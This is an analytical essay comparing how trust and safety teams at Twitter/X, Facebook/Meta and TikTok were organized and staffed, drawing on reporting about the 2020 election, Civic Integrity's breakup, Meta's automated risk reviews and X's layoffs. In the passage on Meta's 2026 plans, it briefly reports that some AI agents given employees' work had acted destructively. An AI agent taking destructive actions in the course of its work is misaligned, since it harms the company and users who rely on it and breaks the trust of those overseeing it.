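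Some of the failure was ordinary mismanagement. In the summer of 2020, Twitter had fired its global head of site policy, who would normally have represented the team to Harvey, and the job was still vacant. The team's manager had been hired to manage people, had no background in policy, and had been in the job about 100 days when the witness complained. The witness suspected that the lawyers' sense of urgency had never reached Harvey. She answered "all of the above" when investigators asked whether her concerns had got lost on the way up or Harvey had disagreed with them.

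The trust and safety team's position under legal explains little of this, because Twitter's lawyers asked for the rule and the head of trust and safety turned it down. Both answered to Gadde, who had the authority to approve it.

### X: one team, two bosses

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and by the following June two heads of trust and safety had quit. PBS reported that the second, Ella Irwin, resigned shortly after Musk criticized the company's handling of a conservative documentary about transgender issues, though she gave no reason. The executive who kept ads away from offensive posts also left. Fortune (2023) reported that both jobs had become harder because Musk was loosening the rules while trying to win back advertisers. He had hired Linda Yaccarino as chief executive partly to repair relationships with them.

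At the end of July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, put trust and safety under both Musk and its chief executive, Yaccarino. Dang (2023), in *X reorganizes trust and safety team under Musk, CEO Yaccarino*, reported that Musk kept product and engineering while Yaccarino took every other division, including legal, finance, sales and operations. Three leaders below them divided the safety work.

The two bosses had different reasons to care about moderation. X had lost half its ad sales and carried $13 billion in debt from Musk's purchase, so Yaccarino needed a platform that advertisers would tolerate. Musk had promised free speech, and some of his supporters feared that Yaccarino would hire more moderators to please advertisers. Hetzner (2023), in *Elon Musk refuses to cede control over Twitter’s flashpoint content moderation team*, interpreted the shared oversight as a concession to those supporters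 and criticized it for blurring responsibility.

Musk owned X and had chosen Yaccarino, so she was badly placed to overrule him if the safety team, which reported to both, appealed to her. The best-known disputes predate the joint arrangement. Before Yaccarino started, Musk insisted that the documentary stay up, although it broke the company's written rules. Days before the July announcement, he said that X would reinstate Dom Lucre, a right-wing influencer banned over explicit images that Musk linked to child exploitation. These cases show that Musk intervened when he cared about a post, but not what happened when he and Yaccarino disagreed. Neither Dang nor Hetzner describes a rule for settling such disagreements.

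Six months later, people close to the team were still unsure where it stood. In *Inside the shifting plan at Elon Musk's X* (Robison, 2024), one source said that trust and safety no longer seemed to be "at the top level", although on paper it reported to the two most powerful people at the company. Another believed that the published rules were a smokescreen for whatever the owner wanted, and added that hundreds or thousands of moderators can't apply rules consistently if the rules keep shifting.

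X's plan for in-house moderators had shrunk as well. The company had intended to start with 75 people in the San Francisco Bay Area and grow to 500 if the trial worked, but Musk preferred Austin because it was cheaper. By early 2024 X was advertising a team of 100 there, and LinkedIn listed about a dozen recent recruits. That January, AI-generated explicit images of Taylor Swift circulated for 17 hours before X blocked searches for her name. The confused reporting line could have caused the delay, but so could X's heavy cuts to its safety staff.

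### TikTok: from the parent's lawyer to the head of operations

TikTok's trust and safety department used to answer to Erich Andersen, the general counsel of TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance. Gutelle reports in *TikTok is reorganizing to put its trust and safety team* that TikTok moved the department in early 2024 to Adam Presser, its own head of operations. Presser reported to TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, rather than to ByteDance's. The department's Dublin-based head, Cormac Keenan, moved into an advisory role.

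Presser had other priorities too. He had recently reorganized operations as TikTok looked for partnerships with creators, brands and publishers, who bring in business. TSPA thinks revenue may take priority over safety in this kind of arrangement.

However, the choice of operations over legal may have been secondary. The move also took the department out of ByteDance's chain of command and put it under an American while Chew was struggling to reassure Congress about Chinese control. Gutelle saw that as the main benefit. If so, TikTok was mostly changing which company's executives were in charge.

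Gutelle wrote when the move became public and gave no enforcement figures, so the move can't be credited with or blamed for any change in enforcement. Even a clear rise in TikTok's removals afterwards would be hard to attribute to Presser, because the department's boss, its head and its place in the corporate group all changed at the same time.

### Twitter and Facebook in the same election

The 2020 election allows a better comparison than TikTok's move because Twitter and Facebook faced the same president and much the same threats in the same weeks.

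| | Twitter | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Executive over both content rules and lobbying | Vijaya Gadde, chief legal officer | Joel Kaplan, head of policy |
| Response to Trump's "looting" post | Warning screen | No action |
| What staff wanted after the election | A rule against coded incitement | A study of false claims that the election was stolen |
| Who refused | Del Harvey, trust and safety | Guy Rosen, integrity |
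| Safeguard the company dropped | Warning screens on election tweets, after November 7 | Cap on group invitations, in December |
| Final say on Trump | Jack Dorsey and Gadde | Mark Zuckerberg |

In Just Security's *Insiders’ View of the January 6th Committee’s Social Media Investigation*, former committee investigators reported little direct evidence that the platforms had held back to protect profits in the 2020 election, though they had expected to find it. They wrote that employees who wanted bold action more often met political resistance. The Twitter witness thought money mattered, because Trump attracted users and traffic, but she put at least as much weight on the fear of looking biased.

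The two refusals in the table came from Harvey, who ran trust and safety, and Rosen, who was on Facebook's product side. Neither was a lobbyist. Executives can evidently anticipate a political backlash without a lobbyist above them to point it out, so moving a team to another department may not fix the problem.

The looting post is the strongest evidence that the difference in structure mattered. Twitter put a warning on it and limited sharing, while Zuckerberg, choosing from Kaplan's options, left it alone. But Dorsey and Zuckerberg might have disagreed anyway. Twitter had also had a policy since June 2019 of putting warnings on world leaders' tweets that broke its rules but were in the public interest, so it did not have to choose between removing Trump's words and doing nothing.

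The comparison suggests that a safety team's place in the organization does not alone decide outcomes, since putting a lawyer in charge did not make Twitter firm after the election. However, the comparison doesn't test the separation that Facebook's employees wanted, because at both companies one executive below the chief executive was responsible for both the rules and the lobbying. A fair test would need a platform where only the chief executive oversaw both.

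Shared political pressure is the simplest explanation for what the companies had in common. YouTube was also slow, banning claims of election fraud only on December 9 and leaving earlier videos alone. Committee staff blamed lax enforcement across the major platforms on a longstanding fear of scrutiny by officials. Where the safety team reported may explain smaller differences, such as how easily lobbyists could get a penalty lifted. At Facebook, public policy staff removed strikes themselves. In the Cotton case, Twitter's lobbyists had to negotiate with the safety team and the decision went to the head of legal, though the tweet still stayed up.

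## Safety work moved into product teams: Civic Integrity and Meta's risk reviews

A month after the 2020 election, Facebook broke up Civic Integrity, the team that had led its election preparations. In 2025 its parent company, Meta, began replacing human risk review with automated review for most new products and features, and gave product teams more say over what counts as risky. Both changes made safety work less separate from product work, and both times the company said safety work would benefit.

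### A team with its own oath

Civic Integrity worked on political misinformation and protected elections around the world. It had about 200 people when Frances Haugen joined as a product manager in 2019, according to Fortune (2021), and roughly 300 by late 2020. Much of what outsiders know about the team comes from the thousands of pages of internal documents that Haugen later leaked. Time reported in 2021 that team members agreed to an informal oath to put the public's interest ahead of Facebook's.

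The oath gave them no authority. Their leader, Samidh Chakrabarti, reported to Guy Rosen, and Kaplan's public policy staff had final approval over their work. They were also unpopular. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* quotes an email in which Rosen assured the head of Facebook's News Feed that he was thinking about the "rocky relationship" between News Feed and Civic Integrity, and that a very small group was exploring new structures. Rosen also wrote in a performance review that Chakrabarti needed to have "zero drama" with other teams to meet expectations. Chakrabarti took this as a veiled warning against dissent. It may have been, but a team that keeps asking others to accept slower growth will cause some drama even if its leader is tactful.

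For the 2020 election, the team developed 63 emergency measures, which staff called "break glass" measures. In a crisis, posts can arrive faster than reviewers can read them, so these measures limited the spread of risky material before anyone had judged it. One was the proportional demotion of likely violations, which Zuckerberg had allowed at full strength only in emergencies. Others froze comments in groups with a lot of hate speech, stopped recommending political groups, or slowed links to unfamiliar websites. The measures also held back harmless posts, and Facebook compared using them to closing all of a town's roads in response to a temporary threat (Riley, 2021, *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection*).

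In September 2020, Civic Integrity staff also formed a Group Task Force with colleagues from engineering and operations. It looked for political groups full of hate speech and calls for violence, and removed nearly 400 of them before the election. Users had seen those groups' posts almost a billion times, according to an internal post cited in an investigation by ProPublica and The Washington Post.

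### From the election to the Capitol

Most of the dates below come from the committee staff's draft. Stop the Steal grew from a single Facebook group into a movement of hundreds of groups.

| Date | Safety staff and emergency measures | Stop the Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Summer to October 2020 | Executives discuss reorganizing Civic Integrity. In October, Facebook turns on many break glass measures. | Trump's campaign runs ads, some of which question the voting process. |
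| November 3–5 | Facebook adds more measures, including one that demotes claims of voter fraud. | The first group gains 361,000 members in under a day, and Facebook removes it. |
| November 30 | Facebook stops demoting claims of voter fraud. | Facebook has acted against 43 of 321 groups. |
| December 2–3 | Facebook breaks up Civic Integrity, which also ends the task force. It halves the demotion of posts likely to incite violence, then ends it. | The first group's founders are on a national bus tour. |
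| December 7–16 | Facebook turns off further measures. | Facebook's security staff judge that the protests are losing momentum. |
| December 19 – January 5 | The team that handles dangerous organizations grows concerned after New Year and asks for a crisis center on January 5. | Trump calls supporters to a "big protest" on January 6. |
| January 6, 2021 | Facebook starts restoring many of the measures. | A mob attacks the Capitol. |

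Facebook eventually turned off at least 34 of the 63 measures. Sources differ on whether it kept the cap on group invitations. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*, an NPR story, reports that Facebook lowered the limit from 100 to 30 after the election and kept it. Committee staff, who had Facebook's list of the measures and their dates, wrote that the cap ended on December 16.

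### Judging groups one at a time

In March 2021, an internal Facebook task force reviewed what had gone wrong. Its report, described in BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*, concluded that Facebook had failed to recognize a movement because it judged each group and page individually. When Facebook removed a group, the organizers often had a backup ready, and its automated systems could not detect harmful groups less than two weeks old.

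The pattern was much clearer across groups than within any single group. Nearly 43% of Stop the Steal groups had at least five items that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89% of all political and social-issue groups. In the biggest Stop the Steal groups, 137 "super-inviters" brought in 67% of the members. These inviters coordinated with one another and lied about their locations.

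Facebook had staff who looked for coordinated networks, but since the Russian interference of 2016 they had concentrated on fake accounts. Most Stop the Steal organizers were real people using their own names. The reviewers called this "coordinated authentic harm", and Facebook had few rules that covered it. According to Riley, they wrote that the early focus on individual violations "made us miss the harm in the broader network". Facebook told BuzzFeed News that the report was not definitive and that many teams were still studying what had happened.

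ProPublica and The Washington Post tried to measure the problem from outside. They used machine learning to pick out 27,000 groups focused on US politics from a set of 100,000 public groups. Those groups had more than 18 million posts between election day and January 6. A keyword search found at least 650,000 posts that attacked the legitimacy of Biden's victory, or about 10,000 a day.

That is probably an undercount, since it leaves out comments, private groups and personal profiles. It is also a poor measure of enforcement, because many of these posts didn't break Facebook's rules. More relevant here, the investigation also found that Facebook removed political groups noticeably more slowly between the election and January 6 than before or after. The removal dates are estimates, mostly based on when a group's last posts appeared.

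### Did the breakup cause the failure?

Haugen thinks it contributed. Fortune (2021) reported that when Facebook broke up Civic Integrity, she stopped trusting the company to invest what was needed to keep Facebook from being dangerous. She contacted the reporter Jeff Horwitz that same day, according to Tech Policy Press.

Facebook denies that it abandoned the work. A spokesperson told ProPublica that the company had integrated Civic Integrity into "a larger Central Integrity team" so that lessons from elections could help with other problems, such as health misinformation. Monika Bickert, who ran content policy, said on CNN, "We didn't dissolve that team", and that it had become part of a bigger one, according to a Media Matters transcript.

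Whether Facebook "disbanded" Civic Integrity is partly a dispute about words. The Information, which broke the news, also reported that the staff were joining Central Integrity under Rosen, who had already been Chakrabarti's boss. So Facebook did not hand election work to the managers of News Feed or Groups, as "disbanded" might suggest. But Rosen split the staff across three teams, one for long-term responses to harms such as inauthentic behavior, one for tools, and one for monitoring and mitigation, and election work no longer had a single leader. Facebook kept many of the specialists, but several people left, and Chakrabarti was expected to look for another role.

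The timing also suggests that the breakup was not the main cause. Facebook had left most of the known groups alone in November, while Civic Integrity still existed. Rosen had probably already rejected Chakrabarti's proposal to study the problem, since Chakrabarti went on leave around the time of the breakup. The slowdown in removals covers the period from election day, nearly half of which came before the reorganization. Executives had been planning the reorganization for months, so it was not a reaction to a quiet election night.

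Turning off the emergency measures probably did more damage than the reorganization. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen wrote that Facebook switched some of them off gradually as warning signs returned to earlier levels, left many on through the inauguration, and could not sensibly be blamed for the attack. Internal data support his first point, since measured incitement had returned to its pre-election level by early December. But the process was less careful than he suggests. Facebook turned off three measures early by mistake, including the freeze on comments in hateful groups, and chose not to restore them.

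Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Facebook to keep the measures on through the Georgia runoff elections on January 5, the day before the attack. On December 3, Facebook's leaders took the position that the measures were for national events that might overwhelm the company's usual processes, and that a state election didn't qualify. That reasoning didn't depend on which team the election specialists had joined on December 2.

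The breakup could still have mattered in the last two weeks. January 6 became the main target for protesters only after Trump's post of December 19. By then, the calm that had justified switching off the measures was over, and Civic Integrity would have been the natural team to reopen the question. Other staff were watching, and Brian Fishman's dangerous organizations team raised the alarm on January 5, but its job was to track banned organizations, not to run the emergency measures. An intact Civic Integrity might have asked for the measures a week or two earlier, though Rosen might have refused again.

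The later record is mixed. The central organization that absorbed the team's work had some success with the problem the review identified. In 2021, Facebook's working groups developed a policy on "coordinated social harm", which let the company act against harmful networks of real people. This is roughly what Facebook had said integration would achieve. But Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding* quotes Chakrabarti's complaint in August 2022 that Meta's plans for the midterm elections did not mention any temporary ranking changes, which he called a "big step backwards from 2020". Chakrabarti had a personal stake in the comparison, and Meta may still have had measures ready that its plans left out.

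### Who checks a new feature

Meta's risk reviews examine products before launch. A reviewer might ask whether a new messaging feature exposes children to strangers, or whether a change to the feed would spread more falsehoods.

Meta's privacy reviews have a legal basis. Facebook reached an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The 2019 settlement added stricter privacy controls and independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* describes a process in which experts from several departments assess about 1,400 products, features and data practices a month and decide what must change before launch. If they disagree with the product team, the dispute goes to product and policy leaders and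 ultimately to the chief executive.

Until 2025, people also did almost all the reviews of risks to minors and of harmful content, and a product team could not launch without their approval. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported for NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Internal documents described a new process:

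1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases it receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them.
3. The team itself confirms that it has met those requirements, and launches.
4. People review the project only if it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback, and the product team makes that call.

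Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union, where platforms face stricter legal duties.

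Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account, telling the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and software applies them. Anything the software flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security.

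Sherman and NPR may well be describing the same system. Even if people write every rule, a product can still launch without anyone outside its team looking at it. The weak point is the questionnaire, because engineers who don't realize that a feature could help someone stalk a former partner may not mention it, and then the software may have nothing to flag. Meta's audits might catch such cases, but only if the auditors look beyond the team's answers.

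Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their evaluations don't mainly depend on privacy. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". But Meta describes privacy as a core component of its engineers' performance evaluations. Both accounts could be true if speed counts for more in those evaluations. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic to automation. She thought that it could cut duplicated work and that Meta needed it to move fast, provided that people checked the systems.

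In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk and privacy teams. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, said technology could now handle routine processes, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). In March 2026, Protti wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that AI usually does a first pass, while experts double-check it and concentrate on new and high-impact cases. He wanted manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

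Protti also wrote that the results were clear, with earlier warnings and more consistent safeguards, but he gave no figures. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviews have become better or only faster without data such as how often human reviewers disagree with the software and how many launches Meta later had to fix or withdraw.

The closest thing to an outcome measure is indirect evidence that major technical incidents and possible data leaks at Meta rose by 40%. The figure comes from InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters investigation. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Meta had dropped much of a plan to hand employees' work to AI agents (*Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, 2026). Code changes had risen by 220% in a year and some agents had acted destructively, so the increase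 in incidents could easily have happened under the old reviews, and nobody has linked it to the new ones.

### Embedding and its limits

The best argument for embedding safety staff in product teams is that they can influence a product earlier. Protti's system can scan proposals and code while engineers are still writing them. Before that system existed, Meta had already placed privacy staff inside product groups, and product teams spent six to eight weeks twice a year planning privacy work. These are Meta's own descriptions, but the logic is sound, and Civic Integrity's strained relationship with News Feed shows what can happen when safety requests come mostly from outside the product team.

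Embedding safety work can also make product teams deal with problems they created. One member of the Group Task Force, who worked on the separate civic team, told ProPublica that it was "not a good state of affairs" for that team to have to remove groups, since Facebook should already have been doing this as part of its normal work. That is a good argument for giving the job to whoever runs groups.

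But a team that runs groups also wants them to grow. In February 2021, weeks after the attack, Facebook's Growth team "urgently" asked to end all the emergency measures on groups. An internal assessment found that lower invitation limits had cut accepted invitations by 16% to 29% and new memberships by 3% to 5%, without a statistically significant effect on the outcomes the company cared about most. It also noted that the limits had held back 400 people in the first Stop the Steal group on November 4 and 250 the next day.

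The Growth team's position was reasonable. The invitation limit's drawbacks appeared in every group and were easy to measure, while its benefits came from a few dangerous groups that barely affected the averages. A team that judges its work by averages will tend to remove such a safeguard, even if nobody on the team is careless. Facebook decided to use the limit only in emergencies.

The other objection to moving safety work into product teams is that no one is responsible for risks across products. Facebook's review is often cited as evidence for this, but Facebook was already judging groups one at a time when Civic Integrity was intact. A separate team therefore doesn't guarantee a wider view, though it does at least have people who can look across products. Chakrabarti proposed to do that after the election, and nobody on the Groups team is known to have done so.

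Meta's questionnaire may repeat the mistake with products, because it covers one project at a time and some risks come from combinations. Bulk invitations and group recommendations might each look harmless on their own form, yet together they helped groups grow faster than Facebook could police them. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, makes the related point that risk assessment requires several kinds of expertise and an understanding of who will use a product and who will be affected. There is no public case yet of Meta's automated reviews missing such a risk, though Meta would be the first to know of one and has little reason to publish it.

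Meta also closed its Responsible Innovation group, another team that could look across products. The group, which Krieger had led, had more than 20 members, including ethicists. It advised Facebook Dating not to offer a race filter, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*. An employee embedded in the Dating team could have given the same advice, but would have given it to a manager who might have wanted the filter.

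Meta's older privacy process suggests that companies can embed safety staff in product teams and still require outside review. Privacy staff worked inside product groups, where they could shape a feature early, but experts outside those groups also had to approve it, with appeals up to the chief executive. In 2025 Meta kept the embedded staff but made outside review the exception, and in many cases let the product team decide when it was needed.

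## Staff cuts and their measured effects: Twitter, Meta and TikTok

Few enforcement figures are available from before and after the reorganizations at Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. Better figures are available for the layoffs at Twitter after Elon Musk bought it on October 27, 2022. These figures come from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which used its legal powers in June 2023 to make the company, soon renamed X, disclose how many safety staff it had and how quickly it answered reports of hate speech.

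The person at the top of a reporting line can control its headcount, and the Twitter layoffs show what can happen when that person makes deep cuts. The effects of the layoffs are hard to isolate, though, because Musk also loosened the rules and let banned users return.

### What X told the regulator

The figures below come from eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), which summarizes X's answers to a notice from the regulator. eSafety found that X had not complied with the notice, and X supplied some of the missing information after the deadline. Staff numbers are for October 27, 2022 and May 31, 2023. The other rows compare January 24 to October 27, 2022 with the seven months after the takeover.

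| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff, with contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators, with contractors | 2,720 | 2,356 | −13% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Median response to hate reports, tweets | 10 hours | 12 hours | +20% |
| Median response to hate reports, direct messages | 16 hours | 28 hours | +75% |
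| Share of hate reports upheld | 0.86% | 0.75% | −13% |

The cuts were smallest among the moderators who read reports. Twitter lost four in five of its safety engineers but only about one in eight moderators, most of whom were contractors. The number of moderators it employed directly fell by about half, from 107 to 51.

Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said the reduction in staff "coincided with" slower responses (The New Daily, 2024), a careful phrase that doesn't claim causation. Slower responses to reports about direct messages matter more than slower responses about tweets, because Twitter had no software to detect hate in direct messages and relied entirely on user reports. It identified just 18 hateful direct messages in 16 months.

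Twitter upheld about 7,400 of 865,000 reports of hateful conduct (0.86%) before the takeover and about 6,200 of 830,000 (0.75%) afterwards. That is a relative drop of about 13%, or roughly one fewer upheld report per thousand reports. eSafety concluded that there was "no significant difference" in how Twitter treated reports. This seems right as a judgment about practical importance, but eSafety can't have meant statistical significance, because with so many reports a gap of this size would almost never arise by chance, unless a great many of them concerned the same few tweets.

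eSafety introduces the counts as reports "in Australia", but the table labels them "Reports from all users", so it is unclear whose reports they include. The counts can be compared over time either way, but they shouldn't be read as worldwide totals.

The two periods also differ in length, at 277 and 216 days. If the counts cover the full periods, hate reports rose by 23%, from about 3,100 a day to 3,800. The number Twitter upheld rose slightly, from about 27 a day to 29, even though it had fewer moderators. By May 2023, there were about 42% more hate reports per moderator than before the takeover. More than half of that increase came from the rise in reports, and the rest came from the loss of moderators. Hate reports are only part of a moderator's work, so this is a rough measure of workload.

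### Did hate speech increase?

Users may have reported more posts because there was more harmful content on the platform. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) examined posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023. It found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher than in the months before Musk bought Twitter, and stayed high until at least May 2023. Racist, homophobic and transphobic posts all became more common, and likes on hateful posts doubled.

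The researchers found hateful posts by searching for words from a list and scoring the results with Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic a text is. They counted a post as hateful if it scored at least 0.7 out of 1. Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) had used much the same method in an earlier study, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*. They built their list by collecting words typical of hate communities on Reddit, asking three people to rate how hateful each word was, and keeping 49. They also tracked tweets containing the word "thing" to check that hate had not risen simply because people were tweeting more.

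Commenting on the 2025 study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Hate speech has increased by 50 % on the social network X* (2025), Amalia Álvarez Benjumea, a researcher at Spain's national research council, pointed out that word lists catch harmless uses of offensive words and miss hatred expressed through euphemism. This is a bigger problem for measuring the amount of hate than for measuring a change in it, because errors that stay the same from week to week won't create a trend. But the choice of words can still affect the size of the measured increase. The 2023 study had found a steeper rise, and the 2025 paper attributes the difference to one word on the earlier list, "retarded", which right-wing users had taken up as a general insult.

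A bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Álvarez Benjumea said that news events or a change in who was using X could also explain the increase. Walter Quattrociocchi of the University of Rome added that toxicity tends to follow similar patterns across platforms whatever their policies. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo called the study robust but agreed that it couldn't establish cause. Hickey and colleagues also say that they cannot attribute the increase directly to any policy at X. They date its start to just before the purchase, so the layoffs can't have started it.

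The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank whose figures eSafety cites, found a change in the same direction. It counted English-language antisemitic tweets from June 2022 to February 2023, and the weekly average doubled after the takeover, from 6,204 to 12,762.

Musk, by contrast, claimed on November 23, 2022, that after an initial spike, impressions of hate speech (the number of times users saw it) had fallen below their level before the purchase. According to Hickey and colleagues, he did not explain how the company had measured this. In March 2023 the company said that hateful tweets containing slurs got 67% fewer impressions each than other tweets containing slurs. This compares two kinds of tweet, so it does not show whether people were seeing more hate speech than a year earlier.

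Musk and the researchers could both be right, since he counted views of hateful posts and they counted the posts themselves. Even with 50% more hateful posts, total views would have fallen if each post lost more than a third of its audience on average. In July 2023 X said that the hateful posts it labeled reached 81% fewer people. At that rate, X would have had to label about four in ten hateful posts to cancel out the increase, and nobody outside the company knows what share it labeled. The doubling of likes suggests that views did not fall, but X changed who could see and like posts during those months, so likes are an unreliable measure of views.

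### Twitter removed little hate before the takeover

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that Twitter's old safety team had kept hate speech under control.

The team started with all 375 million public tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022, five weeks before Musk took over. Other researchers had collected each tweet about ten minutes after it appeared, before moderators had removed much. Native speakers labeled 540,000 of the tweets in eight languages, three people to a tweet, using Twitter's own definition of hateful conduct. Five months later, the team checked which tweets were still up.

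About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter was responsible for only some of the missing 20%, because people also delete their own tweets. It had suspended the accounts behind just 8.6% of the hateful tweets.

Hateful tweets were also only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than harmless ones, depending on what else the researchers adjusted for. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, though there were too few of them to rule out a modest difference. If anything, the hateful tweets with the most engagement were the most likely to stay up.

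The five months ran well into Musk's ownership, so both the old and new teams had a chance to remove these tweets. Tonneau and colleagues mainly blame the old team, because it was in place for the first month and even the most obvious violent hate stayed up through that time. Leaving out accounts that Musk later reinstated did not change the results. Their argument is convincing for tweets that the old team should have caught quickly, but less convincing for the total, since the new team had four months to remove the rest. Still, their view fits an earlier estimate that Twitter removed only 3.6% of hateful English tweets within a month in 2020.

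These results help explain why the share of upheld reports changed so little after the layoffs. Twitter was already rejecting more than 99% of hate reports when it had 4,062 safety staff under an influential legal chief, so there was little enforcement of this rule for Musk to cut. Twitter could evidently act at scale when it wanted to, as it did against scams, although software probably finds scams more easily than hate.

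More staff might still have helped if Twitter had directed them at the right tweets. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by how hateful and popular they are, and moderators start at the top. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of the ranking. With the number of moderators X reported in November 2023 under the EU's Digital Services Act, the system prevented about a quarter of people's exposure to hate, averaged across six languages. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would cost about 1.3% of annual revenue. Because the simulation combines tweets from before the layoffs with staffing from after them, it can't show how much protection the layoffs removed.

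### Separating the causes

Hate speech became more common at X and responses became slower, but several changes could have caused either. Their timing helps to separate them.

Having fewer moderators would lengthen the queue of reports, which fits the slower responses. But the number of moderators fell by only 13%, and the growth in reports put at least as much pressure on the queue. A general shortage of reviewers should also have slowed responses to reported tweets and direct messages by similar amounts, but the delay for direct messages grew far more. Perhaps managers moved people off direct messages, or the tools became less effective.

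Losing 80% of the engineers who maintained Twitter's detection software should matter a great deal, but the effects could take months to appear because old software keeps working until abusers learn to evade it. The most suggestive evidence concerns fake accounts, which platforms mostly catch with software. Musk had promised to "defeat the spam bots", but Hickey and colleagues found no reduction in inauthentic activity and a possible increase. In the 2023 paper, they considered the loss of staff a likely reason. They also acknowledged that bots could make up a larger share of users because human users had left.

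**Restored accounts.** On November 25, 2022, Twitter announced an amnesty for suspended users. Media reports put the number of restored accounts at 62,000, including 75 with more than a million followers. X told Australia's regulator, eSafety, that it had restored 6,103, which eSafety understood to cover only Australia (*Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*). Of these, 194, or about 3%, had been suspended for hateful conduct, and X gave none of the restored users extra scrutiny. Restored users may have helped keep hate speech high into 2023, especially if they had large audiences, but they can't explain the initial rise, which came a month before most of them returned.

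Under a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X began to label some rule-breaking posts and show them to fewer people instead of removing them. This would reduce removals even at a fully staffed company. It shouldn't affect the share of reports upheld, because that share includes every reported post the company judged to break its rules, whether or not it removed the post.

Some Twitter users changed their behavior before the company had changed much. Hickey and colleagues followed 195 people who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022, and found that the share of hate words in their tweets quadrupled immediately after Musk bought the company. Most of Twitter's workforce left over the following month. The researchers chose these users because they had posted hate, so they don't represent ordinary users. Still, the speed of the reaction suggests that they expected Musk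 to be lenient, or wanted to find out whether he would be.

Most likely, the change of owner encouraged more hate speech, while the growing number of reports and the cuts together slowed the response. How much the loss of engineers contributed is unknown. The joint reporting line to Musk and Linda Yaccarino did not affect these results, because X set it up in July 2023, after the period they cover.

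Twitter lost nearly four-fifths of its public policy staff, and its enforcement didn't become any stricter, even though critics had blamed lobbyists for weak enforcement at Facebook. Removing lobbyists' influence can't do much if the owner wants looser rules anyway.

### Meta replaces reviewers with AI

Meta has more or less claimed that software could take over most of its staff's work, which Musk did not claim when he cut Twitter's staff. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was bringing in "more advanced AI systems" to moderate its apps and presented the change as a way to improve enforcement, according to a Guardian report quoted in Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026). The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs that spring, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people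 to different work. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, reports that Meta's leaders had earlier decided to shrink teams by 60%, but Zuckerberg changed his mind.

By June, large language models had taken over about half of Meta's review requests that people used to handle, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story. Four people familiar with the plans told the newspaper that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year. For some types of content, Meta planned to cut human review by more than 90% by the end of 2026. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applies that figure to staff in its headline. The share of staff replaced could be smaller than the share of reviews, because the cases left to people are likely to be the slow, difficult ones.

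In November, several Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had gone badly. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people. Another described going to raise a problem with a moderation team and finding that the whole team was gone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026). Employees said the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often took down posts that should have stayed up. Users also found it harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake.

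Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If both figures are right, the AI catches more violations without the usual increase in wrongful removals. For example, if human reviewers removed 1,000 posts, 800 of them correctly, an AI that found 10% more violations and made 13% fewer wrongful removals would remove 1,054 posts, 880 of them correctly. Its precision would be about 83%, compared with 80% for the humans, and its recall would also be higher.

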